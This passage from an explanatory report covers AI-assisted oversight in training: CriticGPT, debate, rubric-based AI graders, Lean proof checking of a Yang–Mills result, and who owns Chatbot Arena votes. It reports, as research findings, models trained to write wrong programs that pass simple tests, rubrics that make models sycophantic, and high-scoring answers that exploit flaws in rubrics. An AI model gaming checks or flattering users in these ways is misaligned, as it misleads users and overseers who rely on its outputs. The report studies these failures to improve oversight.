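Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and trained with RLHF. This made the training circular, because an annotator who cannot find a bug will also struggle to judge a critique of the code. OpenAI's solution was to have contractors plant the bugs themselves:

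1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes it. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. They record whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, invents problems or nitpicks.
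3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score well.

Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about the critique's other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on the researchers' automated tests.

For comparison, contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

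Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on natural errors in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT had an advantage on the planted bugs because it had trained mostly on bugs of that kind. The natural errors were all ones that a contractor had already found, which gave people an advantage.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques that others preferred to unaided ones 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), described this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time, which does not mean that they found 60% more bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but their critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks.

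OpenAI also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique substantially lowered their rating. In a separate test without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only those the critic had flagged. In about three quarters of the flagged cases, the reviewer did not think the problem mattered much.

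### Why catching more bugs may not improve the labels

A critic can catch more bugs by making more complaints. To control this, OpenAI scored 28 candidate critiques, adding a bonus for each problem listed to the reward-model score, and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus produced critiques that listed more real problems and more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

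The balance matters because RLHF uses the annotator's choice, not the list of bugs. Suppose an annotator compares a correct program with a faulty one. The critic reports the fault in the faulty program with probability h, and reports an imaginary fault in the correct program with probability f. If only one program has a reported fault, the annotator picks the other, and otherwise they guess. The probability of a correct choice is

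h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½ + (h − f)/2

With a critic that catches 60% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 30% of correct programs, annotators choose correctly 65% of the time. With a critic that catches 80% of faults but raises a false alarm on 60% of correct programs, they choose correctly only 60% of the time. If annotators could recognise and dismiss half of the first critic's false alarms, they would choose correctly 72.5% of the time.

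OpenAI measured such choices directly in one experiment, described in the paper's appendix. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a programming-contest problem, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, but the critic got only one attempt, and the researchers suspect that this is why it failed to spot the bugs.

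This result is in an appendix but deserves more attention, because the task is closer to an RLHF comparison than the bug-finding tests are. But it came from an early version of the critic, and a stronger critic might do better. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a policy on labels from assisted annotators. They assume that catching more bugs would improve the policy, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

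The near-experts in the previous section deferred more to an AI grader, which suggests that the annotators who most need an assistant may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI assistants argue for different answers before the annotator. Each can expose the other's false claims, which might go unchallenged if there were only one critic. The annotator may then need to settle only a narrow point, such as whether a quoted sentence is in the passage.

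Debate works only if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. According to McAleese and colleagues, most debate experiments up to 2024 used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debate helped people answer these questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Those questions suit debate because a quotation from the story can often settle the dispute, which isn't possible when the question is whether a research technique will generalise or whether a legal brief should be shorter. The small 2026 experiment on trust in AI assistants is also discouraging. It found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and without that advantage a debate favours whichever side argues better.

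### How AI graders supply a training signal

An AI grader can follow written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). The grader can compare pairs of answers, and a reward model then learns from its choices as it would from a human annotator's. Alternatively, the grader can score the policy's answers directly against a rubric during reinforcement learning.

Meta used direct scoring in an October 2026 experiment, with a common training algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the grader scores them all. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

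advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If they score 7.1, 7, 7 and 7, the first answer's advantage is about 1.73, although its score is only 0.1 higher than the others. A rubric that slightly favours agreement can therefore strongly affect training when the answers are otherwise equally good.

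### Meta's experiment with supportive rubrics

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this experiment alongside their audit of human preference datasets. They started with 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, from research on real conversations with AI, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers.

Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

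The researchers trained a small Llama model separately with each of the 40 rubrics and once with a neutral grader, then tested the models on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. Models trained to emphasise the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, against 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate for the model trained with the neutral grader was 37.89%. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from the emphasised values raising the rate, and the rest from their opposites lowering it.

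| Training steps | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

All 20 pairs differed in the same direction by the end, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it.

The average effect is modest, even though the researchers chose values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment also used only one small model. It shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

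### The value judgment moves into the rubric

Whoever writes a grading rubric decides how much kindness should count when the user is wrong, and that decision applies to every answer the grader scores. In human comparisons, the weight given to kindness comes from many annotators' choices. In Meta's experiment, another language model wrote the rubric, and the researchers had not told it how to weigh support against correction.

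People can at least read a rubric. Anyone reviewing the social harmony rubric could see the instruction to avoid correcting users and delete it, whereas researchers needed a regression and a large audit to show that HH-RLHF's annotators leaned towards agreement. But reading a rubric doesn't reveal every problem. In the rubric experiment described earlier, most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which looks reasonable but made the answers longer.

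A grader can also apply a good rubric badly, so developers need human labels to test the grader. Earlier research has found that AI graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking for such failings brings back the cost that graders are meant to avoid, and cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labels from expert oncologists.

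Their method reduces the human work needed to check the grader, but it still relies on human judgments. Several AI models score all the answers, and the researchers calculate how closely the grader agrees with the other models. They then draw 20 random samples of the answers, choose the one in which this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the answers, and send only that sample to people to judge. Compared with a single random sample, this reduced the error in estimating the grader's reliability by 18.7% on average.

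### Experts' standards for AI graders

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, to put experts' reasoning into an AI grader's rules. Senior practitioners judge real AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of examples. Engineers then adjust the grader until it reproduces those labels, without changing the standards to suit it.

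The first application is to answers about the news. Two experts independently applied the standards to test examples, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared the grader's labels with these final labels. In the table, α measures agreement between the two experts, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. F1 measures how well the grader reproduced the final labels. Its maximum is also 1, but the two scales are not comparable.

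| Judgment | Agreement between experts (α) | Grader against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Only agreement on political lean fell short of the researchers' target of 0.67. The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own methods of grading sources, without giving them the experts' standards or labels. The expert-based grader scored 0.79 at detecting bad sources, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents' graders scored 0.03 and 0.30.

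Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone cannot replace expert guidance, but their comparison shows only that a grader needs to be told which standard to apply. The experts had defined what counted as a bad source, including commercial content and outlets writing outside their main competence, and the agents did not know this definition, so the comparison does not show that the experts' standard is better. Even the expert-based grader's overall scores for an answer's sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

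The rules on neutrality are also open to dispute. For example, refusing a user's request to argue for one side counts as a failure of neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about such rules and that another panel might set different ones. When experts cannot resolve a deep disagreement, the majority decides, so the minority view is lost, much as it is when a developer pools comparisons.

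The proposal is still better than letting a model write the rubric unsupervised, because outsiders can criticise the named standards and the measured agreement. It may work less well where experts can't agree on a standard or the AI model can't apply it. In *TASTE*, for example, no leading model was clearly better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred. Forum AI also designed its graders to evaluate finished answers, so a policy trained to score well with them might find weaknesses that the tests did not reveal.

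### What a proof checker settled about Yang–Mills theory

A verifiable reward does not depend on a grader's opinion. In mathematics, the strictest check comes from a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a Lean-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

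OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts released that day "raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A five-member committee chaired by the physicist David Gross took on the Yang–Mills proof. On 3 November it was checking whether the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

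Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on the review later that month in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

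A valid proof can fall short when the formal statement is weaker than the claim it is meant to express. Suppose someone announces a proof that there is a prime number above a million, but the formal statement requires only an odd number above a million. A checker will correctly accept a proof using 1,000,005, which is odd but divisible by five. A proof using 1,000,003, which is prime, would also pass the stronger test. The Yang–Mills submission was like this second proof.

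The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect missing credit, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. The committee's decision to withhold the material during its review was controversial too. It released everything it still held on 25 November and called for an open discussion among physicists about how long such groups should withhold results.

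Wrong statements also occur outside physics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody could prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

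The post also examines the collection of results that OpenAI had published earlier in October. In about 38 of the 290 that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may assume that the check covers the main theorem.

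Checking the statement can be a large job. When the AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the meaning of the formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most difficult definitions.

### Which answers a machine can check

The Yang–Mills committee was reviewing a finished result, but the same division of labour applies when a machine check supplies a training reward. The policy earns the reward for meeting the formal requirement, whether or not that is what the developer wanted. In the 2024 experiment with time-limited evaluators, for example, training produced wrong programs that passed simple tests. A proof leaves less room for this because it covers every case in the statement being proved, not just a few examples.

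| Task | What a machine can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Every step of the proof | Whether the statement is the intended one, and who deserves credit |
| Mathematics with an answer key | The final answer | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Programming | Behaviour on the chosen tests | Untested cases, and whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Research reports | Whether a quotation appears in its source | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
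| Legal and business advice | Format, arithmetic and some references | Judgment, emphasis and most of the quality |
| Comforting someone | Almost nothing useful | Whether the reply helps this person |

Machine checks are therefore most useful for verifying part of an answer. A developer can use them to check the arithmetic in a business plan, but still needs someone to judge whether the plan is sensible.

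### What people still have to judge

Critics, graders and machine checks differ in what they leave to people, and in how far a single human mistake spreads.

| | AI critic | AI grader | Machine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must judge | Whether each reported flaw is real and serious | What the rubric should reward, and whether the grader applies it properly | Whether the tests or formal statement capture the task |
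| When they judge | At every comparison | When writing the rubric and checking samples | When setting the task |
| A mistake affects | One label | Every answer graded with the rubric | Every answer to that task |

One of CriticGPT's examples shows how tests, an AI critic and an AI grader could work on the same answer. A user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have allowed files in "/safedir-old". Tests would reveal the flaw only if they included such a folder. CriticGPT pointed out the flaw but also overstated other problems in the code, so a reviewer still had to decide which problems mattered. An AI grader might have penalised the flaw if its rubric included security, but the rubric's author would have had to decide how to weigh security against simplicity.

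If expert time is short, developers should spend it on rubrics, tests and formal statements before individual comparisons, because mistakes there affect many more answers. They should also have experts check a sample of the highest-scoring answers, which are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the rubric or the tests.

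## Who owns a vote: Chatbot Arena and the rights in a preference dataset

Developers still need people's judgments, which some companies collect as a business and Chatbot Arena gets for free. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena, the company that runs the site, sells analyses based on these votes to AI developers. Whether the visitor, the developers or Arena owns a vote depends on the country and on which part of the record is in dispute.

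### From university project to company

Chatbot Arena began in May 2023. Ten months later, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind it, described it as an open-source project run with a laboratory at UC Berkeley. By then it had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models.

In April 2025 the founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported their promise that the site would stay neutral. LMArena, as the project was then called, said in its announcement that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted reliable evaluations.

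In September 2025 the company behind Chatbot Arena launched a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from its users. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million and that users had submitted more than 10 million evaluations. The revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so it may not recur.

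Investors valued the company at $600 million in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, after a funding round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. By October the valuation was $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The university system whose researchers started the project thus holds a financial stake in it, while voters get free use of the models.

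### One record, several kinds of rights

Suppose a teacher in Lyon asks Chatbot Arena for a funny poem about the school's broken boiler. Models from OpenAI and Google each write one, and the teacher votes for the second. Arena stores the prompt, both poems and the vote alongside millions of other records.

| | Copyright | EU personal-data law | Trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The teacher's, if original enough | Applies if it can identify the teacher | Unlikely |
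| Answers | Probably nobody's | Applies if they concern an identifiable person | Unlikely |
| Vote | Nobody's | Applies while it can be linked to the teacher | Worth little alone |
| Whole dataset | Arena's, for any original selection or arrangement | Applies to each identifiable record | Arena's, for unpublished parts |

Copyright protects original human expression in both the United States and the EU. A detailed prompt can qualify, but "How many r's are there in strawberry?" is too short. A US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author, so OpenAI's model cannot be the author of its poem. How much a user must contribute to become the author is less settled, though the US Copyright Office considers a prompt alone generally insufficient.

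A vote contains almost no expression for copyright to protect. In the United States, the effort of collecting millions of votes does not create copyright either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that a compilation needs some originality in its selection or arrangement. A curated set of votes might qualify, but the copyright would cover only the curation, and others could still use the individual votes.

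The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the teacher a stronger position. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, and noted that they also relate to the examiner. In 2025 it held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. A vote stored with the teacher's account is therefore very probably personal data. But under the 2025 ruling, the same vote may not be personal data for a company that receives it without identifiers and has no reasonable way to find out whose it was.

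The teacher can ask Arena for a copy of the vote, object to some uses of it or request its deletion. These personal-data rights do not amount to ownership, and the GDPR does not entitle the teacher to a fee when Arena uses the vote.

EU law also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Only makers based in the EU can normally claim it, so Arena, an American company, cannot. A European competitor could also have trouble claiming it, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent creating data does not count towards the right, while money spent collecting existing data does. It is debatable whether a website that asks people to vote is creating data or collecting it.

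Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This could cover Arena's unpublished votes in the United States and the EU. It cannot cover votes Arena has already released, and it does not stop a competitor from collecting its own.

### What voters agree to

Because these laws leave so much of the record unowned, contracts matter more. As between Arena and its users, the company's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated February 2026 and governed by Delaware law, treats the user as "the owner of all right, title and interest in Your Content", which includes prompts and the models' answers. The agreement cannot settle claims by anyone else, such as a newspaper whose article a user has pasted into a prompt.

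The ownership clause does not mention votes. They may count as "other input to the Service", which the definition of users' content lists after prompts, comments and questions. If they don't, Arena could argue that votes are part of the service, which it claims to own.

The ambiguity makes little difference to what Arena can do. Users grant it a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence to their content, including the right to earn money from it and to pass these rights to others. The licence is not exclusive, so the teacher could in principle give the same record to a competing dataset. But another clause forbids users to sell, distribute or commercially exploit the models' answers, so the teacher may not sell the two poems about a boiler despite owning them on paper.

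Arena's *Privacy Policy* is clearer about votes, listing "votes/ratings" among the personal information Arena collects. It allows Arena to give this information to AI developers "for their use in evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". Arena's *How It Works* page for new voters also states that Arena shares some of their feedback with developers.

In an older FAQ, LMArena assured visitors that shared data was "always anonymous and never linked to you". Removing account details does not guarantee this, because a prompt can identify its author, as the teacher's might if it named the school.

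Arena also states that it does not "sell" personal information as US state privacy laws define the word. One reason may be that, under its policy, users "direct" Arena to disclose their information to the developers whose models they use. California, for one, does not treat a disclosure as a sale when the consumer has directed it. Voters in other states may have fewer rights, since *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) describes American privacy protection as a patchwork of state laws without federal regulation.

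The irrevocable licence does not cancel the GDPR rights of the teacher in Lyon, because people cannot sign those rights away in a website's terms. The rights may still be hard to exercise. Arena warns that it may be unable to verify requests from people without an account, and so may be unable to honour them. It can delete its own copy of a vote, but not the copies that others have made of a public dataset. Deleting a record also does not undo any training that has already used it.

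### Which developers get the data

Arena's licence lets it share votes but does not require it to share them equally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at or with Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

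OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models whose weights anyone can download, but whose training data and code are not fully public, received an estimated 29.7% between them. The 41 fully open models together received 8.9%.

The figures come from how often each developer's models took part in comparisons, which depended on several of Arena's decisions:

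- **Sampling:** On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons. The highest daily figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.
- **Private tests:** Developers could test unreleased models on the site, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants of a model instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
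- **Retirement:** Arena removed a larger share of open models than of proprietary ones, and a removed model receives no more prompts.

These percentages measure access to prompts better than access to votes. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends there. But users vote on Arena's site, so the developer learns the result only if Arena shares it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often don't see the prompts either. Under the policy Singh and colleagues describe, these developers could use public data or request 20% of the records involving their models, including votes.

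To estimate what the data is worth, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

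The 70% version won more than twice as often as the version without Arena data, but did slightly worse on MMLU, a general exam. The model apparently learned from the data how to handle the kind of prompt Arena's users write. Access to recent prompts may be especially useful, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

The experiment provides little evidence about votes, however, because the researchers trained the models on example answers and did not fit a reward model to people's choices. The gain may come entirely from the prompts and answers.

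### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the findings. It objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so a gain there does not prove a gain on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation is good evidence that the test ranks ordinary models correctly, but weaker evidence about a model trained on data so similar to the test.

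LMArena also says the paper undercounts open models, putting their share of the total at 8.8% when it should be 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about the definition of "open". The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open models, and adding its 29.7% for other downloadable models gives about 39%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena argues that any developer may privately test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 variants would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response did not address the main problem, that developers could keep their other variants' scores unpublished.

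The reply is more convincing about rankings than about data. Even if private testing barely changes a model's score, each extra variant brings its developer more prompts. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, which also favours developers that are already ahead. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena can still sample new and leading models more often, but it now promises to publish a list of retired models, as the researchers had recommended.

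Singh and colleagues argue that Arena is unfair because people gave their time to a community project and the companies with the most resources benefited most. They don't show that Arena broke any promise to its voters about who would receive their data.

### Public datasets and the model providers' terms

Developers without this access can use public preference datasets, whose licences vary.

| Dataset | Licence | Main condition |
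|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Arena, 33,000 conversations | CC BY for prompts, CC BY-NC for answers | No commercial use of the answers |
| Arena, 100,000 comparisons | CC BY for prompts | Model providers' terms apply to the answers |
| Community Alignment | CC BY | Credit the source |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | CC BY | Credit the source |

CC BY is a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit, and NC means "non-commercial". HelpSteer3-Preference comes from the chip company NVIDIA, and Lambert counts it among the largest recent releases of human preference data. Neither Arena licence mentions the votes, which copyright probably does not protect.

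A licence can grant only the rights that the publisher holds. Anthropic's own models generated the answers in HH-RLHF, so Anthropic could release them as it liked. Arena's answers come from models made by dozens of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long forbidden customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. A startup that trains a chatbot on Arena's 100,000 comparisons may therefore be free to use the prompts but not the answers.

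Downloadable models can carry similar conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using its answers to improve other language models. Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required the name of any resulting model to begin with "Llama".

How far such terms reach is uncertain. A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and a startup that downloads a public dataset may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. If copyright doesn't protect the answers either, OpenAI would have little basis for a claim against the startup. But most AI startups are customers of at least one of these companies, which could close their accounts or argue that they broke the terms. A cautious company may therefore avoid the dataset even if no court has decided the question.

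Arena has published about 1.9 million votes without the conversations. Anyone can use them to recalculate the rankings, but they cannot be used to train a reward model because they show only that one model beat another. A company that controls the answers therefore has some control over how the votes can be used, although it has no claim to own them.

HelpSteer3 avoids most of this problem because NVIDIA took the answers from models whose licences permit commercial use. The drawback is that comparisons are most useful when the answers resemble those of the model being trained, and the strongest models usually have the strictest terms.

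### Rating buttons in ChatGPT and Claude

People also supply preference data when they rate answers inside a chatbot. Under the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, turning off training in the settings did not cover these ratings, though many users who opted out may assume it did. If a user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's terms made the same exception for feedback, and the company could keep the conversation for up to five years.

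Suppose someone who has opted out pastes in a letter from their doctor, asks several questions about it, and gives the last answer a thumbs-up for its clear layout. The company may then use the letter as well as the rating. A thumbs-up is useless without the answer it refers to, but the company doesn't always need the whole conversation.

Google collects similar material from developers who use its AI Studio. When they submit a rating, Google also receives the conversation history, any uploaded files and the settings used, according to its *feedback policies*.

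The legal basis for this is that the user chose to send feedback. That argument is reasonable if the button is clearly labeled with what it will send, but weak if the explanation is in a policy that few users read. A developer could easily fix this by letting users send the rating with only the latest answer.

### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that now require developers to describe their training data. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of that data, using a template from the European Commission. The Commission's guidance covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it applies to preference data. The template also includes a question about whether the provider trained on users' interactions with its models.

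The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement power to begin in August 2026. So far the duty has produced little detail, as the Google and OpenAI summaries described earlier show. For private datasets that are not publicly known, a general description is enough, so a developer need not reveal how many votes it bought from whom.

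California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians, including those released since 2022. Its definition of training includes testing and fine-tuning, so the law covers preference data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

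AB 2013 is more useful on ownership, because it requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their training data. But a developer that trained on Arena's data could presumably name Arena and leave out the people who voted. Neither law lets those people withdraw their votes or claim a share of the proceeds.

### Giving voters a stake

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, propose that people who give feedback to improve a model should receive an ownership stake or governance rights. They note that OpenAI's Sam Altman had expressed interest in giving such people credits, and suggest that developers could also try some form of "shares" in the model. For a well-defined group, such as artists whose work trains an image model, they suggest a data trust, a non-profit that represents the group in dealings with developers.

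One extra vote is worth almost nothing, but the average vote is worth much more. If a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 comparisons, one more win raises its share from 50% to 50.02%, and nobody would pay for that. Dividing Arena's $100 million of annualised revenue by 10 million evaluations, however, gives $10 each. That is far more than Arena could pay, since the revenue also has to cover staff and computing, and it reflects the company's software and reputation as well as the votes. A 5% share would still come to 50 cents a vote, which is not negligible next to the dollar or more that a paid comparison costs.

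The two calculations explain why a single voter has no bargaining power but voters as a group might have some. Arena's terms make it harder for voters to act together, because users who do not opt out within 30 days must take most disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions.

Paying for each vote would also damage the data. People would vote quickly and often, and some would use bots. Arena already bans users from "paying or accepting any compensation in exchange for votes" because bought votes could distort the rankings. Huang and Siddarth raise a related worry that individual ownership of data would reward people for being "more online".

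The other objection is that voters consented. They accepted the terms and got free access to leading models, which many would consider a fair exchange. Early voters also had some warning that others might profit, since the site reserved the right to release their conversations under CC BY or a similar licence, which allows commercial use. Consent is a good answer to a claim that Arena took the votes unlawfully, but it is a less persuasive reason to keep the terms as they are, because people who helped a university project in 2023 could not have known it would become a company worth billions.

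A data trust could negotiate better terms only if it could withhold something. Arena's licence to past votes is irrevocable, so a trust would have to bargain over future ones, and enough voters would have to stop voting if the talks failed. Arena's voters are scattered and often anonymous, so such a boycott is unlikely. A trust suits smaller groups whose judgments are hard to replace, such as specialist lawyers or speakers of a language with little online text.

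The draft *Terms and Privacy* for a public data pool would require more specific consent, since users would have to opt in explicitly before their conversations were added. But the draft also includes a perpetual licence to any feedback users provide, so voters may have little more control than they do under Arena's terms.

Governance rights look more practical than payment for a site like Arena. An elected panel of voters could help decide which developers receive data, how much of it becomes public and how soon. The panel could address the unequal access that Singh and colleagues found, without rewarding people for voting more often. Arena would have to check voters' identities, and so collect more personal information, to stop developers from filling the electorate with their own staff or fake accounts. Before setting up a panel, Arena could state in its terms who owns a vote and offer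 every developer the same share of the votes on that developer's models.

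## Preference data held by vendors: Scale AI and Mercor

A developer that needs comparisons on particular tasks by a particular date can't rely on volunteers the way Chatbot Arena does, so it usually hires a data vendor. Scale AI and Mercor are two of the best known, and each has worked for several competing developers.

### How a developer buys comparisons

The developer and the vendor first agree on instructions, often long documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The developer has to book work in sought-after subjects, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. The vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. In an example from Lambert, a small contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the two sides narrow down what the developer wants, and the developer throws out a larger share of the work than later. By week four or five, the data should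 be visibly improving the model.

At $10 a comparison, $500,000 buys 50,000 comparisons, or about 8,300 a week. If the developer discards half of the first two weekly batches, it keeps about 41,700, at an effective price of $12 each.

This schedule leaves little time to correct mistakes. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a six-week contract at the AI company Hugging Face, which was buying human preferences for the first time. The team was not ready to turn the data into better models, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a finished model.

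A buyer cannot judge data without examining it, but a buyer who has examined it can copy it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls this the verification paradox. Weekly delivery eases the problem when a developer commissions new comparisons, because the developer can inspect the first batch and ask for changes before the vendor has produced the rest.

Buying the data does not guarantee free use of it. Default contract terms often forbid open release and tend to be in the fine print, so a developer that plans to publish the data has to notice them and negotiate. Vendors have a reason to include these terms, since a public dataset could replace work they hope to sell to someone else. Small buyers may have little leverage, because vendors give priority to large contracts and influential names. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had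 promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

### Why vendors see unreleased models

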